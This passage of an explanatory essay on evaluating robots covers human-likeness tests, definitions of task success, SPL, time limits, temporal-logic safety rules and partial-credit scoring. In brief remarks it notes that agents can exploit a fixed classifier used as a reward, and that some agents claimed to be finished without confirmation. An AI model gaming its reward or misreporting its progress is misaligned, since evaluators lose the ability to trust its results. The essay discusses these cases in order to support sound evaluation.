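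A program that copied the operator perfectly, through the same screen and connection, would also have failed. The fair target for such a program is the score a real person gets in the same body, with the same delays and after the same instructions. If four out of 20 judges correctly identify the human-controlled character as human, a program that also convinces four has matched the human score. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future trials include both human-controlled and program-controlled characters and tell participants that both are included.

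In a 2011 experiment, *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, participants exchanged glances with a virtual face and judged whether a person or a computer was moving its eyes. It was always a computer. The face followed the participant's gaze towards an object between zero and six times out of six. This design can show which behaviour makes people answer "human", but it can't measure whether they can recognize a real person.

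Typed tests also need a human score. Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, studied people whom judges at the Loebner Prize, a chatbot competition, had mistaken for machines. Those people could write whatever they liked, while someone who has to act through a robot's arms or a cartoon penguin has fewer ways to seem human.

### Response times

Francesca Ciardo, Agnieszka Wykowska and a colleague reduced the test to the timing of a button press. In their 2022 experiment, two people in separate rooms each sat beside an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and shared a simple task of responding to shapes and colours. The robot pressed its button either when the person in the other room pressed theirs or at times set by a program. According to IIT, the Italian institute where they worked, the program slightly varied an average human response profile. The program's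 reaction times stayed within the human range, but their distribution differed in shape from that of human reaction times.

After 100 rounds, participants judged whether a person or a program was controlling the robot. Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that they were right 50 per cent of the time when the program was in control, and more than 50 per cent of the time when a person was. Wykowska concluded that the robot had passed, because participants could not tell which was controlling it.

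The program fails under the parity rule, however, because judges who were right about it half the time also called it human half the time, and they called the real person human more often than that. If they recognized the person 60 per cent of the time, for example, their overall accuracy would be 55 per cent and their d′ about 0.25. The program passes only if the evaluator applies the chance rule to the program's trials alone. IVO's AI would fail by that rule because judges identified it correctly 78 per cent of the time, although they were almost as likely to say "AI" when a person was in control.

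### Judging from video

Many judges can watch the same recorded behaviour, but they can't do anything to test it. Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, showed 60 judges pairs of videos of a character running to a goal in a video game. In most pairs, a human player controlled one character and a trained agent the other. Judges picked out the human 84 per cent of the time against one agent and 77 per cent against a second. When the videos showed the two agents side by side, judges usually found the first more human-like, even though it was easier to tell from a person.

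Devlin and colleagues also had to cut footage that judges could have used to identify the human. Human players ended their recordings by hand, so their characters stood still for the last few seconds.

In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) built a new agent for the same task. During training, it lost points for swinging the camera, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and it could turn by finer angles than its predecessors. Each judge compared six pairs of videos. An agent passed if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the judges' median accuracy included 50 per cent. The two older agents failed, with median accuracies of 83 per cent. The new agent was the first to pass, with a median of 50 per cent.

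That criterion is less strict than it sounds. A judge who sees six pairs can get only a whole number right, so the median tends to stay at three. The median score would still be exactly 50 per cent if judges had a 57 per cent chance of being right on each pair. The new agent's reported interval of 0.50 to 0.50 reflects this coarse scale more than high precision.

The question put to judges had also changed, from which video was "more likely to be human" in 2021 to which one "navigates more like a human would in the real world" in 2023. Milani and colleagues reworded it because game designers want convincing characters and don't need players to believe that a person is in control. But people playing a game often run about in ways they never would on a street, so a judge could recognize the human player and still reasonably pick the other video.

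### A close score that hides a gap

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, tested agents that control a simulated hand. They built a library of short, human-like movement sequences from recordings of people opening a door, hammering a nail, twirling a pen and moving a ball. Their agents learned by trial and error which sequence to use next.

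In one test, 19 evaluators repeatedly chose the more human-like of two videos. They preferred the best agent in 71 per cent of its comparisons and the human recordings in 74 per cent of theirs. These similar rates don't show that the agent was nearly as human-like as the people, because many of its comparisons were against other agents, some of them very unnatural. In a separate test that always paired an agent with a human, evaluators took the best agent for the human only 39 per cent of the time.

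The two sets of figures are consistent. There were seven agents and one set of human recordings, so each contestant had seven possible opponents. If every pairing counts equally, and the humans and the best agent each win about 76 per cent of the time against the other six agents, then a 61 to 39 win for the humans over the best agent brings their totals to 74 and 71 per cent. A three-point gap in the ranking can therefore hide a 22-point gap in the comparison that matters, between the humans and the best agent.

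The 39 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from 76 judgements, with each evaluator making one comparison on each of the four tasks. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 28 to 50 per cent. The evaluators could probably tell the agent from a person, but only a larger study could settle the question.

Making the agent more human-like also made it less successful at hammering a nail. An agent trained by a standard method succeeded in every trial, while the version restricted to human-like sequences succeeded in 56 per cent. On the door task, the standard agent succeeded 96 per cent of the time by pressing the handle with the back of its hand. One evaluator complained that it had "opened the door rudely", though a buyer who only wants doors opened might still prefer it.

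### Movement without appearance

Anyone can recognize a metal humanoid by its appearance, so watching one walk is a poor test of whether its walk looks human. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, removed this clue by taking the movements from videos of people and robots and showing them on the same featureless digital body. They made 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoids, covering 15 kinds of action. Thirty raters scored every clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human).

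Li and colleagues say that a robot passes if evaluators cannot reliably tell whether a robot or a person performed the movement. Their raters scored the movements instead of deciding between human and robot. People averaged 4.43 for jumping, and real robots 1.20. The gap was smaller for walking, at 3.92 against 2.61, and smallest for dancing, at 3.47 against 2.26. These averages don't show how often the raters would have correctly told robots from people.

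The human scores are again needed to interpret the robots'. People averaged only 3.13 for skiing, so an evaluator who set the pass line at 4 would fail real skiers. In a separate trial, a newer robot, XPeng's IRON, scored 4.36, higher than people's averages for walking, running or dancing. People can also fail the test on purpose. When Li and colleagues asked some volunteers to imitate robots, the volunteers' scores partly overlapped with the robots', and in some matched pairs of dances the person and the robot scored almost the same.

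Removing appearance introduces errors. The software that produced the digital bodies was designed for people, and the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test* acknowledges that fitting robots to a human shape causes some failures. The researchers discarded clips in which the body jittered or took up impossible poses. That was sensible if the software caused these faults, but it may also have removed some of the least human robot movements.

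They also excluded the five raters whose scores differed most from everyone else's. This is common when the aim is a stable average, but it suits a human-likeness test less well, because a rater who disagrees with the rest may be careless or may have noticed something the others missed. Under Harnad's standard, nobody should be able to tell the machine from a human, so an evaluator using it would want to test those five again before excluding them. The raters were all students and researchers aged 20 to 30, and people outside that group might notice different things.

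### When a classifier can tell

A trained program can also act as the judge. Devlin and colleagues trained several classifiers on their navigation recordings, and the best two correctly distinguished human from agent 85 per cent of the time on new recordings. *I-Robot*, a 2026 paper, presents a classifier for humanoids that uses only a sequence of poses. Its dataset covers 38 humanoid platforms and 11 kinds of action. The classifier is intended for forensic use, because a humanoid in ordinary clothes could be mistaken for a person in surveillance footage and give someone a false alibi.

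Suppose a robot's walk fools every human judge but not the classifier. The robot still passes if the aim is for people to feel at ease with it, because they will never notice the difference. An investigator checking an alibi needs the classifier's answer. So does a scientist who claims that the robot moves as people do, because if the classifier can reliably tell them apart, that is evidence of a real difference, even if people can't see it.

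However, a classifier may distinguish people from robots by something other than their movement. One trained on Devlin's uncut videos could have learned to detect players who stood still at the end. One trained on reconstructed poses could learn the errors that the software makes on robots. To rule this out, a researcher could record people and robots in the same place, process the recordings identically, and test the classifier on robots that were not in its training data.

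Even a real difference between the robot and people may be no larger than the differences among people. A classifier can learn to recognize one person's walk among many, even though that person is human. The evaluator can therefore apply Feather and colleagues' standard for animals and test whether the classifier separates the robot from people more easily than it separates one person from the others.

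Detecting a machine is also easier than measuring how human it seems. Devlin and colleagues' classifiers separated people from agents well, but agreed poorly with human judges about which of two agents was more human-like. Li and colleagues trained a program on their raters' scores, and its predictions for new clips were off by 0.58 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, was off by at least 1.26 points with every wording of the instructions they tried.

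Li and colleagues suggest that their program could also reward robots for human-like movement during training. Devlin and colleagues advise against using their own classifiers as a training reward, because an agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier's mistakes and earn high scores for movements that people still find strange. A robot trained on such a reward needs to be tested by new human judges, or at least by a classifier that played no part in its training.

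## When a task counts as done

An evaluator can write down the result a robot must produce instead of comparing the robot with a person or an animal. A goal such as "the cup is upside down on the rack" describes a single instant, but a trial lasts for minutes, so the goal can lead to several success conditions.

### Four versions of one goal

In the dishwasher trial, let g(t) mean that every item sits where the water can clean it at time t, and let r(t) mean that the robot is following some rule, such as breaking nothing, at time t. Suppose the robot let go of the cup at 9 min 10 s, and the cup stood upside down for 1.5 seconds before it toppled. The robot stopped at 9 min 20 s.

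| Version | The trial passes if | Verdict on the toppled cup |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at some moment | g(t) is true at least once | Pass |
| Holds at the end | g is true when the trial stops | Fail |
| Held for a set time | g stays true for h seconds without a break | Fail if h is 5, pass if h is 1 |
| Reached within the rules | g(t) is true at least once and r(t) is true throughout | Pass if the rule is "break nothing", fail if it is "let nothing fall over" |

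A robot can pass a test that requires it to hold the goal for a set time but fail one that checks the state at the end. For example, it might leave the cup standing for a full minute and then knock it over while closing the door. It can also pass the check at the end without holding the goal long enough, if the trial stops in the second and a half before the cup falls. An evaluator can combine criteria, for example by requiring the goal to hold for the last five seconds with nothing broken at any point.

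Many robotics papers use the weakest criterion, which counts a trial as a success if the condition is true at any time step. *SOLE-R1* (2026) does this, even if the robot only lifts an object briefly. *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023) explains why this can be too generous. In one of its tasks, a robot pushes a cube to within 2 centimetres of a target. The cube is much more likely to slide through the target by accident than to stop there, so the paper calls a trial a success only if the cube is in place at the end.

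A policy that moves at random seldom benefits from such accidents. In a test described in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026), random actions met the success condition once in about 4,500 trials. The weak version helps a half-competent policy more, because such a policy often brings the object to the right place but fails to leave it there.

Stricter conditions specify how the object must come to rest. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026), a robot pulls a mug into a six-inch square, and the mug must still be inside after all motion has stopped. *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) counts one cube as stacked on another only if the upper cube is within set position tolerances, stationary, and out of the robot's grip. Without the last requirement, a cube could pass while the gripper was still holding it up.

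In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) check for success only in the last 3.3 seconds of each simulated trial. Their robot packs a soft toy, which the simulator represents as 3,095 points, into a box. The trial passes if more than 3,050 of the points are inside the box for over 30 of the last 100 video frames, or about one second in total. The toy can therefore bounce a little, but the trial fails if the toy is in the box only early on.

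A metric's name is not always enough to tell which version of success it measures. *NestedVLA* (2026) reports "success_once" on two benchmarks and "success_at_end" on a third, where the robot has to complete a chain of five tasks. Here "success_at_end" is the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole chain. It is unclear from the name whether the result of the first task must still be in place after the fifth.

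### How much the choice changes the score

*ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024) reports both kinds of success for a simulated robot that tidies apartments. One of the robot's tasks is to pick up an object and return its arm to a resting position without exceeding a limit on total collision force. Two of the methods tested use reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error, and a third uses imitation learning, in which a policy copies recorded demonstrations.

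| Method | Success at some moment | Success at the end | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, one policy per object | 81.8% | 73.4% | 8.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, one policy for all objects | 71.6% | 59.1% | 12.5 |
| Imitation learning | 61.1% | 59.4% | 1.7 |

In the tidying task, in apartments where the policies had trained, the all-object policy beat the imitation policy by more than 10 points when success at any moment in the trial counted. The two were level when success was measured at the end. The difference between the two measures was much larger when the all-object policy had to pick up an apple in apartments it had not trained in. It succeeded at some moment in 67 per cent of trials but was still successful at the end in only 26 per cent.

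Of the 12.5-point gap for the all-object policy, 12.2 points came from trials in which the robot picked up the object and then exceeded the collision limit. The robots rarely dropped anything, but the limit applies to the force added up over the whole trial, so a robot that keeps brushing against the furniture will eventually exceed it. The imitation policy probably lost less because Shukla and colleagues trained it only on demonstrations that succeeded without dropping the object or exceeding the limit.

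Many benchmarks can't detect such a gap because they end the trial as soon as the goal is met. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) describes this procedure for RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The first successful moment is also the trial's last, so the first two versions always give the same result. Under this procedure, the dishwasher trial would end at nine minutes and ten seconds with the cup standing, before it falls.

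*SPECOLA*, by Immanuel Ampomah Mensah and Hadas Kress-Gazit, tests whether a goal stays true after the robot first reaches it. One task in LIBERO, a popular set of simulated household tasks, is to put two mugs on two plates. A policy called OpenVLA-OFT had succeeded at this task in 47 trials. Mensah and Kress-Gazit replayed all 47 and let the policy run for one more second. The goal stayed true for the whole second in only 16 of them. In one of the others, a mug had touched its plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted the mug 26.5 millimetres.

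Some of the other 31 trials may have been on their way to success. A robot that touches the plate, adjusts its grip and then sets the mug down properly would meet the goal, lose it and then meet it again. Checking only the second after the first success would fail that robot, but the "held for a set time" version would pass it if the mug later stayed put. An evaluator would have to let the 31 trials run for longer to find out how many would have ended well.

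In a LIBERO task that involves placing a pot on a stove, *PermVLA* (2026) let three policies continue from the same starting state to the limit of 520 actions. One reached the goal and kept it. Another gained and lost the goal repeatedly and finally left the pot on its side. This was a single hand-picked case, so it does not show how common such behaviour is. *LEAF* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which logs each time a robot completes, undoes or restores part of the task. An evaluator can use this log to distinguish a robot that succeeds cleanly from one that corrects its own mistakes.

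### Why the agent may have to declare that it has finished

If a benchmark stops the trial at the first success, the agent doesn't have to judge when it is done. The software has the goal's location and halts the robot there, whether or not the robot could have recognised that it had arrived. A household robot has to make that judgement itself. If it can't tell when the table is clear, it may keep reaching for plates that are no longer there.

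In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended that agents that have to find their way to a place or an object be given a special action, DONE, and that an agent's position be judged when it takes that action. If it never does so, it fails the trial, even if it spent the whole time next to the goal. They objected to ending a trial when the agent comes close enough, because an agent might "merely stumble upon the goal".

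Robots that handle objects have similar trouble recognising when to stop. In *APT* (2026), a robot had to clear clutter away from an object and put the object in a container. It sometimes kept pushing after it had grasped the object, instead of moving to the container. In another task, it put the object in a box but left out the last step, closing the box. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) reports that some failed trials ended early because the agent claimed without confirmation that it had finished.

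An evaluator can measure both mistakes. *SEES* (2026) adds an output to a robot policy that signals when the task is complete. It scores this output on how often it wrongly signals success and on how many time steps separate the signal from the true moment of completion. (An automatic success detector can also make this judgement from outside the robot.)

If a robot has to declare that it is finished, it can fail the test even after doing the work. Suppose it has properly loaded all six items at eight minutes but is still nudging the rack when the ten minutes run out. Under Anderson's rule, it fails. That seems harsh to someone who only wants clean dishes, but reasonable to someone who wants to know when it is safe to close the door. In the original trial, the robot stopped by itself with the cup on its side. If stopping counts as declaring, it declared too early, since it had 40 seconds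 left to pick the cup up.

### Success weighted by path length

Anderson and colleagues also wanted a single score that would reward an agent for taking a direct route. Their measure is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of trials. For trial i, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it did not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible route to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. A successful trial scores the shortest length divided by the actual length, and a failed trial scores 0. Without the "max", an agent could score above 1 by stopping slightly short of the goal, since by default it succeeds if it declares that it is done within twice its body width of the goal.

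Suppose an agent makes four trips to a refrigerator, each with a shortest route of 10 metres. It succeeds after 10 metres on the first trip, 12.5 on the second and 20 on the third. On the fourth, it reaches the refrigerator but never declares that it has finished. The trips score 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0, so the agent's success weighted by path length (SPL) is 2.3 / 4, or 0.575, while its success rate is 75 per cent.

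Anderson and colleagues measured distances along routes the agent could travel, because an agent on the wrong side of a wall may be a metre from the goal in a straight line but still have a long way to go. They called SPL stringent, and expected 0.5 to be a good score in complex buildings that the agent had not seen. They suggested measuring people on the same routes to get a better idea of what scores to expect.

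An agent that always arrives but walks twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.5, and so does one that takes perfect routes but fails half the time. Most people would prefer the first in their home. SPL also doesn't measure time, so standing still for a minute or turning on the spot doesn't lower an agent's score. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) proposes a measure based on time instead.

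Navigation competitions soon adopted the recommendations. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) describes how the organisers of challenges at a major computer vision conference turned them into detailed rules, including the stop action. Researchers who test agents on finding a single object still commonly report both success rate and SPL. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) surveys some newer benchmarks that send an agent to several goals in succession. An evaluator who uses SPL there has to choose between scoring each leg separately and scoring the whole journey. The two methods can give quite different results if a detour on the first leg leaves the agent closer to the second goal.

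### Time limits

An evaluator has to stop a trial eventually, and a robot that is still working at that point usually fails. The time limit can therefore decide which of two robots looks better. Suppose a careful robot always loads the dishwasher properly if given enough time, and its finishing times are normally distributed, with a mean of nine and a half minutes and a standard deviation of one minute. A hasty robot finishes in about six minutes but fails one trial in five. With a ten-minute limit, the careful robot passes about 69% of trials and the hasty robot passes 80%. With a twelve-minute limit, the careful robot passes about 99%, while the hasty robot's pass rate stays the same.

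| Time limit | Careful robot passes | Hasty robot passes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 31% | 80% |
| 10 minutes | 69% | 80% |
| 11 minutes | 93% | 80% |

If the test had a ten-minute limit, a buyer would probably choose the hasty robot, although the careful one never makes a mistake. The evaluator could avoid misleading the buyer by letting each trial run past the limit and recording when the robot finished. A late finish would still count as a failure, but the buyer could see that the robot only needed more time.

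Shukla and colleagues separately report trials in which a policy picked up the object but ran out of time. On the tidying task, this happened in 3.3 per cent of trials for their imitation policy and 0.2 per cent for each policy trained by reinforcement learning. The 200-step limit therefore lowered the imitation policy's success rate by up to about three percentage points more than it lowered the others'.

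*FailPoint-X* (2026) gives a robot either 1,200 steps or 1.1 times the average length of the demonstrations for that task. If the demonstrations average 300 steps, the tighter limit is 330. A robot that passes only under the looser limit can do the task, but takes over 10% more steps than the average demonstration.

A step limit may hide how slowly a policy chooses its actions. If the simulator waits for each action, 1,200 steps cover the same simulated time whether the policy takes a hundredth of a second or ten seconds per choice. In the real world, a glass would keep rolling towards the edge of the table while the robot chose its next action.

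Limits on failed attempts can also stop a slow but sound policy before it finishes. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) gives a robot three minutes to complete all of a task's steps, but ends the trial sooner if the robot fails three subtasks in a row or causes a dangerous event such as a collision. Ending a trial after a collision protects the equipment. The rule about failed subtasks saves time, but it also prevents the evaluator from learning whether the robot would have recovered.

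A longer trial does not always help a robot pass. If the goal only has to be true at some moment, extra time can turn a fail into a pass but not the reverse. If the goal has to hold at the end, the robot may undo its own work in the extra time. A longer trial also gives it more chances to break a rule.

Some researchers combine success and speed in one score. *RecastVLA* (2026) gives each successful trial the fraction of the time limit that it used, gives each failure 1, and averages the results, so lower is better. If p is the success rate and r is the average fraction used in successful trials, the score is 1 − p + pr. A robot that succeeds 90 per cent of the time and uses 80 per cent of the limit when it does scores 0.82. A robot that succeeds only 20 per cent of the time but uses 10 per cent of the limit when it does gets the same score. If an evaluator publishes only this score, readers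 can't tell which robot is more reliable.

### Writing the condition as a formula

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time. Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced it in 2004. An evaluator can use it to combine a goal, a holding time, a time limit and a safety rule in one expression.

Suppose the evaluator wants the following: "within 600 seconds the cup is within 3 cm of its place and stays there for 5 seconds, and grip force never exceeds 20 newtons". Let d(t) be the cup's distance from its place in centimetres and f(t) the grip force in newtons. STL needs only three more symbols here:

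- F[a,b] means "at some time between a and b seconds from now".
- G[a,b] means "at every time between a and b seconds from now".
- ∧ means "and".

The condition then becomes:

F[0,595] G[0,5] (d ≤ 3) ∧ G[0,600] (f ≤ 20)

The first half requires the cup to stay within 3 centimetres of its place for five seconds, starting at some time in the first 595 seconds. The limit is 595 so that the five seconds fit inside the ten minutes. With a limit of 600, the cup could arrive at the last moment, and the trial would have to run five seconds longer before the evaluator could reach a verdict. The English sentence allows either reading, and the evaluator may not notice this until choosing the number.

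STL also provides a margin, called robustness. It is positive if the run satisfies the condition and negative if the run violates it, and its size shows by how much. *SPECOLA* sets out the rules for calculating it. For a simple limit, the robustness at each moment is the limit minus the measured value. For "and", it is the smaller of the two parts' robustness values. For G, it is the lowest value in the period, because the condition must hold throughout. For F, it is the highest value, because the condition only has to hold once.

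Centimetres and newtons can't be compared directly, so it is no use to take the smaller of 1.2 centimetres and 1.5 newtons. One solution is to divide each margin by its limit. Take a run in which the robot places the cup and it stays there, never more than 1.8 centimetres from its place during the best five seconds, while the grip force peaks at 18.5 newtons:

- Position: (3 − 1.8) / 3 = 0.4
- Force: (20 − 18.5) / 20 = 0.075
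- Robustness of the whole condition: the smaller of the two, 0.075

The run passes, but only narrowly, because the robot nearly squeezed too hard.

Now take the toppled cup, with the same peak force. It stands 1.8 centimetres from its place for a second and a half, then falls and comes to rest 4.5 centimetres away. Any five-second stretch includes time before the cup was in place or after it fell. The best available stretch is one after the fall, when the distance is a steady 4.5 centimetres:

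- Position: (3 − 4.5) / 3 = −0.5
- Force: 0.075
- Robustness of the whole condition: −0.5

The run fails. If the evaluator deletes G[0,5], the cup only has to be in place at some moment, so the position margin rises to 0.4 and the run passes with a robustness of 0.075.

*SPECOLA* automates such calculations for nine simulation environments and benchmarks. It uses versions of the operators that cover the preceding seconds, so it can update the margin while the robot is still moving. It relies on the simulator for the exact position of every object and the force of every contact. It has not yet been extended to real robots, whose sensor readings are uncertain and arrive at different times.

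### Runs that succeed while breaking safety rules

Mensah and Kress-Gazit used STL to check a LIBERO task in which a robot turns on a stove and puts a pot on it. The policy OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, and the policy π0.5 succeeded in all 50. They then checked contact forces on the robot against a 140-newton limit based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. The forces exceeded the limit in 42 of OpenVLA-OFT's 49 successful trials and 47 of π0.5's 50, always while a finger was pressing the stove's button.

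Because most of these violations were brief, the two researchers wrote a second rule that allowed forces above 140 newtons if they stayed below 280 and dropped back within half a second. Only 15 of OpenVLA-OFT's successes and 12 of π0.5's broke this rule. The change of rule reduced the share of successes counted as unsafe from about 90 per cent to 27 per cent, although the robots' behaviour was the same.

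In a much broader comparison, *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 policies on LIBERO and on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, using eight kinds of STL rules. For example, contact force must not exceed 200 newtons, and the robot must not move an object unrelated to the task by more than 5 millimetres or tilt an object it is carrying by more than 15 degrees. A rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle if its task is to slide it into a wine rack.

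Fifteen policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of their LIBERO trials, but each broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 per cent of trials. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56 per cent of its successful trials. In a small test on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues judged 4 of 26 successes unsafe.

Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest success rate on RoboCasa-365, 81.9 per cent, but ranked sixth of nine policies for safety because it kept all the rules in only 50.1 per cent of trials. The safety ranking also gives credit for safe failures, so a robot that never moved would come first. The "reached within the rules" version counts only trials that are both successful and safe. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded but broke a rule in 37.7 per cent of all its trials, so its score on this version is 44.2 per cent, still the highest of the nine.

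A check of the final state would catch some of these violations and miss others. It might reveal a displaced salt shaker but not a blow to the cupboard. Objects that the robot wrongly pushed aside usually stayed out of place for a long time, but excessive forces were brief. A typical force violation in LIBERO lasted a single control step.

Counting violations also treats a force of 201 newtons the same as one of 500. Fan and colleagues therefore score each violation by how far it exceeds the limit, with a score of 1 for anything at or above a level they regard as severe. For contact force, the limit is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so 201 newtons scores 0.005 and 300 scores 0.5. Each trial receives the score of its worst violation. On RoboCasa-365, a policy called π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, but its violations were the most severe on average.

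The limits are debatable. *SPECOLA* and *SafeVLA-Bench* both cite ISO/TS 15066, but one sets its force limit at 140 newtons and the other at 200. The specification concerns contact between robots and people, and neither paper's simulations included people. Pressing a stove button with 150 newtons may be harmless, although the same force against a hand might not be. Simulated forces may also be inaccurate, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. When they changed their limits moderately, the ranking of policies changed little, so their rankings are more trustworthy than the percentages.

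Sometimes the task or the rule may be at fault. In one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful trial by every policy broke a rule. The policies may not have learned to do it gently, or it may be impossible to do without touching the drawer. An evaluator could check by having a skilled person operate the same robot. If the person also breaks the rule every time, the rule probably needs to change.

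### What a formula leaves out

One objection to formal conditions is that they miss what people care about. The householder wants clean dishes, and "within 3 centimetres of its place" is only a substitute. If the toppled cup had come to rest 2.5 centimetres from its place instead of 4.5, it would have satisfied the formula while lying on its side, because the formula has no term for the cup's orientation. Its robustness would still have been 0.075, the same as for a cup that stayed upright. The margin measures how securely a run meets the written condition, so it can't reflect a requirement the evaluator forgot to include.

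A formula can also mark a successful trial as a failure. In the task with two mugs, LIBERO requires the centre of each mug to be less than 30 millimetres horizontally from the centre of its plate. π0.5 failed five of its 50 trials by this measure. Mensah and Kress-Gazit found that all five were within 4 millimetres of the threshold, and that both mugs were resting on their plates in each one. In all 50 trials, then, π0.5 put the mugs on the plates as instructed.

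Nobody can check a condition that hasn't been stated. An evaluator who rejects the formula and relies on common sense is still applying some condition, but the robot's builder can't design for it, a second evaluator can't apply it, and the first may apply it differently next week. The researchers who disagreed about the ice-pouring robot would still have had to decide for themselves what to value, but writing a rule would have made them do so before the robot started.

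Mistakes are also easier to find when the rule is written down. The researchers found the five near misses with the mugs because they had a margin for every trial and looked at the ones near zero. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* describes a simpler safeguard, which is to watch the recording of every run that the software marks as a success. This can catch a cup on its side, but it misses good runs that the software marked as failures, so the evaluator should watch some of the failures too.

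After finding a mistake, the evaluator can add "and the cup is tilted by less than 15 degrees" to the formula. To avoid favouring a particular robot, they should apply the new version to every robot's recorded runs and then confirm the result with new trials. The same precaution is necessary when engineers train a robot to satisfy the rules. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 further on their safety labels, and the share of trials in which it kept every rule rose from 85 to about 91 per cent. Because the same rules supplied the training labels and the test, the improvement is good evidence that the robot follows those rules more often, but weak evidence that it has become safer in ways they do not cover.

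## Partial credit and where to set the pass line

A robot that loads five of the six items has a success rate of zero, the same as one that never leaves its charger. A success rate can also hide improvement. If engineers improve a policy from doing nothing to doing 90 per cent of the task, its success rate stays at zero.

A progress score is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the task the robot completed in a trial. The evaluator has to decide what counts as a fifth or half of the task, and several reasonable ways of deciding this give quite different scores for the same run.

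### Counting conditions at the end

BEHAVIOR is a collection of simulated household chores, each with goal conditions written in a formal language. BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Evaluation and Rules* defines a trial's score as the fraction of these conditions satisfied when the trial ends. If a robot can meet a goal in more than one way, the organisers score it on the version it came closest to completing, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. They rank teams by average score.

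By this method, the run with the toppled cup scores 5/6, or 0.83. Only the final state counts, so a robot that loaded all six items and then pulled the rack onto the floor would score 0.

*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results of the latest challenge, in which their team, IF1001, came second. The 2026 winner fully succeeded in 48.2 per cent of trials and had an average score of 0.683. A full success scores 1, so those trials contributed 0.482 to the average. The other 0.201 came from the 51.8 per cent of trials that failed, which therefore averaged 0.39.

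| Team | Average score | Full success | Average score of failed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 0.260 | 12.4% | 0.16 |
| The North Star, 2026 winner | 0.683 | 48.2% | 0.39 |
| IF1001, 2026 runner-up | 0.615 | 41.2% | 0.35 |

The two years are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 contest had 50 tasks and allowed twice the average human time, while the 2026 contest had 100 tasks and allowed one and a half times. But in their own runs on the 50 older tasks, He and colleagues averaged 0.588 under the tighter limit, against 0.261 for the 2025 winner, so easier new tasks do not fully explain the improvement.

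The score also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the goal. Suppose the evaluator of the table-clearing robot adds six more conditions, one for each item being unbroken. The run with the toppled cup now scores 11/12, or 0.92, and a robot that never moves scores 0.5 for leaving the crockery intact. *PAIR* (2026), which tests household robots in a smart home, avoids this by ignoring any condition that was already true when the robot received its instruction. The one exception is a first navigation step, which still counts if the robot starts within range.

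### Crediting stages along the way

A test that checks only the final state gives no credit for a good grasp if the object ends up back on the table. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaFine, a framework that divides a long task into stages, each with its own acceptance criteria. To put a peg in a hole, for example, a robot has to grasp the peg, align it and insert it.

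All five policies that Xu and colleagues tested on this task had success rates between 0 and 3 per cent, but the policies differed more in the earlier stages. OpenVLA-OFT grasped the peg in 47 per cent of trials and aligned it in 19 per cent, while π0.5 grasped it in 39 per cent and never aligned it. The researchers suspected that the part of π0.5 that processes camera images was limiting it. When they replaced only that part, the policy grasped the peg in 67 per cent of trials and aligned it in 32 per cent.

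Scoring by stages also commits the evaluator to one way of doing the job. A robot that slid a plate off the table straight into the rack would earn nothing for "grasp the plate", although the plate would get just as clean. Some measurements taken along the way also don't show progress. In one of MetaFine's rotation tasks, a policy scored 0.90 for smooth movement but succeeded only 10 per cent of the time.

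### Points and penalties

Competitions often use points. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026) describes the workplace contests at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August. In a hotel event, more than ten teams had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock guest rooms and make beds. Judges considered how many tasks each robot completed, whether it collided with anything and how smoothly it worked. In a restaurant event, robots had to set a microwave timer to five minutes and lost points if they were more than a minute off. They could lose points for spilling too much of a drink. Remote-controlled robots earned half as many points as autonomous ones.

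The one-minute tolerance acts as a pass line within the score. A robot loses points for setting the timer to 6:05 but not for setting it to 5:55, although the snack would come out much the same. Unless the judges deduct more for larger errors, setting it to 20 minutes loses no more points than setting it to 6:05.

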